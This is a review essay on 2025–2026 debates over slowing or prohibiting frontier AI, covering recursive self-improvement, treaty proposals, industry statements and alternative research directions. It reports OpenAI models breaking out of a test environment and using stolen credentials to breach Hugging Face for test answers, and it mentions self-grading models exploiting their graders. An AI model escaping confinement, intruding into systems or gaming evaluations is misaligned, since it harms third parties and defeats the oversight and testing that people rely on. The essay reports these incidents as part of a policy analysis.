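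Funders have mostly paid for research too. Longview Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and a centre at New York University supported the survey by Dreksler and colleagues. Restrictions on grants for building conscious AI, which Fernandez and colleagues wanted, do not seem to have become common.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested how five models from different companies treated other AI agents in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress, and to build protections, such as a way to leave, into its own experiments on other models. Cassel and colleagues warn that such concern could make misaligned models more likely to cooperate with each other. They measured behaviour, so their results do not show whether any of the models felt anything. If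 the agents expressing distress could feel it, the experiment may have harmed them, which is the danger Metzinger saw in the research he called for.

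## Calls to slow or prohibit frontier development, 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and November 2026, campaigners, laboratory employees and then the heads of several AI companies called for limits on frontier AI. Unlike Metzinger, who wanted a moratorium on conscious AI to protect the machines, they wanted to protect people. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors.

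### Why self-improvement became the main worry

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would build a successor that was better still, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, points out that the idea remained abstract until recently, when models became good enough at programming, mathematics and long research tasks to make it plausible.

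Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code added to its codebase. Anthropic later put the share above 90% in the filing for its stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites that figure, along with a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which found evidence that AI had nearly doubled the speed of development.

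The danger is largely that development could outpace testing. Suppose a laboratory produces a new model every six months and needs three months to test it and fix the problems it finds. If AI cuts the interval between models to one month and testing still takes three, the laboratory is always relying on models that nobody has finished testing. It could use AI for the testing too, but then it would have to trust the kind of system it is meant to be testing.

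But writing code is only part of research. Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and programming, and half waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would double the speed of research. To make research ten times faster, AI would also have to learn as much from far fewer experiments.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, emphasises that self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell whether a change was an improvement. Models that train themselves do well at code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and worse at other tasks. Automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to check, and some models that grade their own work have learned to exploit the grading.

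In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). Limits on this process make an explosion less certain, but a much milder acceleration could still outpace testers and regulators. Conitzer argues that researchers lack a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. If so, nobody can assess the risk by weighting each outcome by its probability.

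### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than people at all cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did people with otherwise very different views, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

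The signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The first condition is precautionary and puts the burden of proof on developers. The second is deliberative and gives the public a veto even if scientists are satisfied. The 2023 letter had complained about "unelected tech leaders" but gave the public no part in the decision. The new statement did not explain how to measure public buy-in, or in which countries.

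The condition about scientists is also hard to apply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) asks what a council of experts would have to decide. If it estimated the overall chance of catastrophe, governments might reject its answer because they cared more about unemployment, or were more or less cautious than the council. If it judged progress on a list of specific technical problems, developers would have a strong incentive to satisfy the list without making AI safe. None of the earlier arms-control and environmental treaties Finke examined specified conditions that would end the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

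Critics of a prohibition can also object that scientists may need to build something close to superintelligence before they can agree that it is safe. Butlin and Lappas made a similar point about research on conscious AI. Supporters can answer that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, which their makers can't yet reliably stop from misbehaving.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, drafted a treaty to show what a prohibition would require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations anyone could use to train a model:

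- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could do as they liked.

Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit but only about a week to pass the lower one, so small secret projects could still train models that were supposed to need approval. Algorithms also improve, which lets developers make a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research on algorithms too, and enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip monitoring.

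The treaty is much broader than the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence might suggest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that was not superintelligent, took about four times as many operations to train as the treaty's upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and impose costs on industry. Someone could sincerely sign the statement and still think these drawbacks outweigh the treaty's benefits.

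### A request for tools

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them internet access, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

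On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the speed of automated AI development. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By mid-September there were 1,386.

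The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of slowing down later. They disagreed about this in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who signed later, warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

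They argue that verification tools are needed because each company and country is afraid to slow down alone, and could not trust the others to keep an agreement without a way to check. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but they could not learn from this whether people or AI agents were designing the next model. To find that out, somebody would have to see what happens inside the companies.

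### Amodei's essay

In early September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, putting the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports both men's statements. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said no laboratory could responsibly keep expanding at full speed for much longer.

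A few days later, Amodei (2026) went further than the July statement, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In an essay earlier that year, he had said he didn't see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop. He now thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

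Amodei's most specific proposal was to put outside evaluators inside the companies. According to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), they would have "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, to monitor safety practices. Amodei also wanted the leading companies to coordinate with help from democratic governments, and those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

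Huamani collected other technology leaders' replies. Altman supported pacing but said it did not mean stopping. He said progress would still be rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures take time and money. OpenAI had already said it would support international rules for deciding when development should slow or stop. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out on X that OpenAI had meanwhile tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states.

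Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction of Amodei's plan but thought the details needed work. He had proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry, that would test models for dangers to national security. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk doubted that officials understood AI well enough to judge a new model, and suggested giving competitors a week or two to look for problems in it. Competitors would have the skill and motive to find faults, but they might also exaggerate them to delay a rival.

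Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He thought each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because it would face "significant liability" if they caused harm. Liability works best when the company can pay for the harm. If a model caused a disaster on the scale that Hubinger fears, no court could make Meta compensate the victims. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Customers punish companies for unreliable products, but a cyberattack may hurt people who were never customers of the company whose model carried it out.

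Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed both "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, but he did not want a handful of companies to control the process and called for broad representation from different countries and fields, including universities. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, made a similar objection more forcefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A company could not answer this deliberative objection by choosing a safer speed.

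### The argument from competition with China

The Trump administration's main reply was that the United States could not risk slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters".

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" agreed with Bessent that slowing down alone was dangerous, so they wanted an international effort. His argument counts against their proposal only if China would refuse a deal or cheat on one, which it may well do. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

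Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that China would need around six months to catch up if American companies stopped. A three-month delay would therefore leave the United States in front, but it could not repeat the delay many times, and Chinese companies might use the time to learn from American models already on sale.

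Bessent also assumed that the leading country would control what it built. If the first country to automate AI research loses control of the result, it gains nothing from being first. As in Grace's 2022 game, much depends on whether anyone can persuade the rival to wait. Conitzer has since analysed the narrower question of whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice.

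The administration was already delaying some American models. Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in the summer, and that officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 made OpenAI release it in stages. These measures limited who could use the models, but a company could still use its own for research. The measures would not have slowed recursive self-improvement, and might have freed some chips for it.

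### Progress or dilution

| Demand | What should happen | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop tools that would make slowing possible | The US government, with other countries |
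| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Improve models more slowly and let outside evaluators into companies | Companies, with help from governments |

Over three years, the most prominent demand changed from stopping development to preparing to slow it down. This can be seen as progress. Nobody could have checked whether laboratories were obeying the 2023 letter, which Altman had criticised for its lack of technical detail. By 2026 his own chief scientist was asking for a verification system, as were many people who would have to operate it. A prohibition would also need such a system, and most of the treaty by Scher and colleagues is about verification. People who want a ban and people who want only a slowdown therefore have reason to work on it together.

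The other view is that the companies weakened the demand until they could sign it. The July statement contains no date, speed limit or danger sign that would require anyone to stop. It also drops the condition of public support. In November the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while telling investors it was a competitive advantage. It publicised a statement condemning Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance", whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI. The institute's claim that experts agree self-improvement will rapidly produce uncontrollable systems is too strong, but its complaint about Anthropic's conduct doesn't depend on that claim.

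The July statement treats an objection as a technical task and leaves the decision to a government. Neither is necessarily evasive. Engineers would have to solve hard problems before countries could trust a slowdown. But developing the tools takes time, and if AI research is as close to full automation as the signatories say, companies that wait for the tools before slowing down may finish automating it first. Asking for tools can therefore usefully support restraint, but is a poor substitute for it.

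Some later proposals restored part of what the July statement had left out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, companies in several countries would move towards it slowly and disclose everything except their models' parameters. Amodei also became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, which proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit comes much closer to demanding that companies not build something.

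### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from the leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before any of these statements. Twenty of the researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said in some form that it would make the other risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

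Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Many others doubted that the process would be explosive, most often because they expected computing power to run short. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected that having good ideas would be harder for AI.

Laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Laboratory researchers said they had seen progress firsthand and had watched earlier objections fail. Some participants replied that companies have to impress investors and tend to attract true believers. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

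The interviewees were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies if AI crossed them. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, can stop reflecting the danger it is meant to represent, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to enforce. A laboratory researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". Others feared that a limit would come too early and block useful work, or too late to matter. Almost all favoured some form of transparency, such as making companies report how far they had automated their research.

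Transparency matters more if companies stop releasing their best models. Of the 20 participants with a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models internal if they could do AI research, and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found through a search for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts. Field alone developed the categories for the answers. For some questions, Claude sorted the transcripts, even though some participants worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, which help explain why so many laboratory employees later signed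 a request for monitoring tools.

A newer survey suggests support for restraint has grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% preferred slower progress. Researchers may have changed their minds after a year of rapid advances, but differences in respondents and question wording could also explain part of the gap. The newer figure combines support for slowing development with support for stopping it, so it does not show that a majority favours a halt.

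Among the American public, 64% also think AI is developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a September poll that found Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

### What had changed by December 2026

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face breach. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

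OpenAI then described new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough. The company reviews each model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release.

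The safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as precautionary critics had asked. The pauses also show that a leading company can stop its most important work for a week or two and survive. But each pause began after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI decided when to resume, even though a company that reviews its own evidence has a strong reason to find it convincing.

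Outside evaluators could reduce this problem, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving them the access that Amodei described. But access alone does not let them stop anything, and they could end up as powerless as Amsterdam's Participation Council. How much they help will depend largely on who pays them and whether they may publish their findings.

The Future of Life Institute points out that in early 2026 Anthropic abandoned promises to pause unsafe development. The company said in its filing for investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

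On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *Claims Journal*, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it awkward for the companies to argue that the danger is imaginary. A court may still decide that a general fear of catastrophe is a matter for legislators. If the companies lose, other executives may be less willing to voice such fears publicly.

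### Changing direction instead of speed

Three papers from 2025 argue that AI researchers are pursuing the wrong goal. Slowing development would not address this objection, because a company that took twice as long would still be pursuing the same goal.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model only processes text and doesn't affect what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, it chooses which tools to use and when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs its own code without human control. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that each step up increases the risks to safety, privacy and security, since an agent with more freedom can turn one mistake into a long series of harmful actions. They accept that agents are useful,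 but want people to keep control over what agents can do.

The usual objection is that agents are useful because nobody has to supervise every step. A person who approves hundreds of actions a day will soon stop reading them, so human control would be nominal. The ban would also be easy to evade, since hardly any company would admit that its agent had no limits. Companies have meanwhile been giving agents more autonomy, and Anthropic says it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into Hugging Face. The incident supports Mitchell's warning, but it also shows that a system's formal limits may not hold.

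In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?*, Bengio and colleagues propose a different approach, which is to build a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. They think the danger comes from combining great intelligence with such goals, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. One part of the Scientist AI would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show its uncertainty. Such a system might help with medical research. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots also blocked actions, but it applied rules instead of estimating probabilities.

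The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose might not stay harmless. A user could ask which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. With a few lines of code, the user could automate this loop and turn the system into an agent. Companies would have a reason to do this, since customers pay more for finished work than for advice. The proposal therefore still needs rules about how people use the system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, with about $30 million to develop the system.

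The broadest criticism came from Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, including Mitchell, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. The paper argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement because researchers mean different things by it, that vague goals encourage bad science, and that calling AGI the goal makes a choice about values look like a neutral technical aim. It also argues that researchers who assume a general system will eventually do everything can put off deciding what it is for, and so never have to consult the people it will affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to choose more specific goals, pursue many different ones, and include more people in the choice.

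The main argument against Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that general models have succeeded. The same language models now write software, prove theorems and summarise documents, and a committee choosing specific goals in 2018 would probably not have planned for all of that. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept this and still ask who chose AGI as the goal, and what researchers might have achieved with the same money elsewhere. Their complaint that the term is vague also still applies, since people disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

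The machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2025, and many researchers appear to share its priorities. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people that year, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The largest companies continued to pursue AGI. In September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its leaders and Nvidia's Huang spoke openly of the arrival of AGI.
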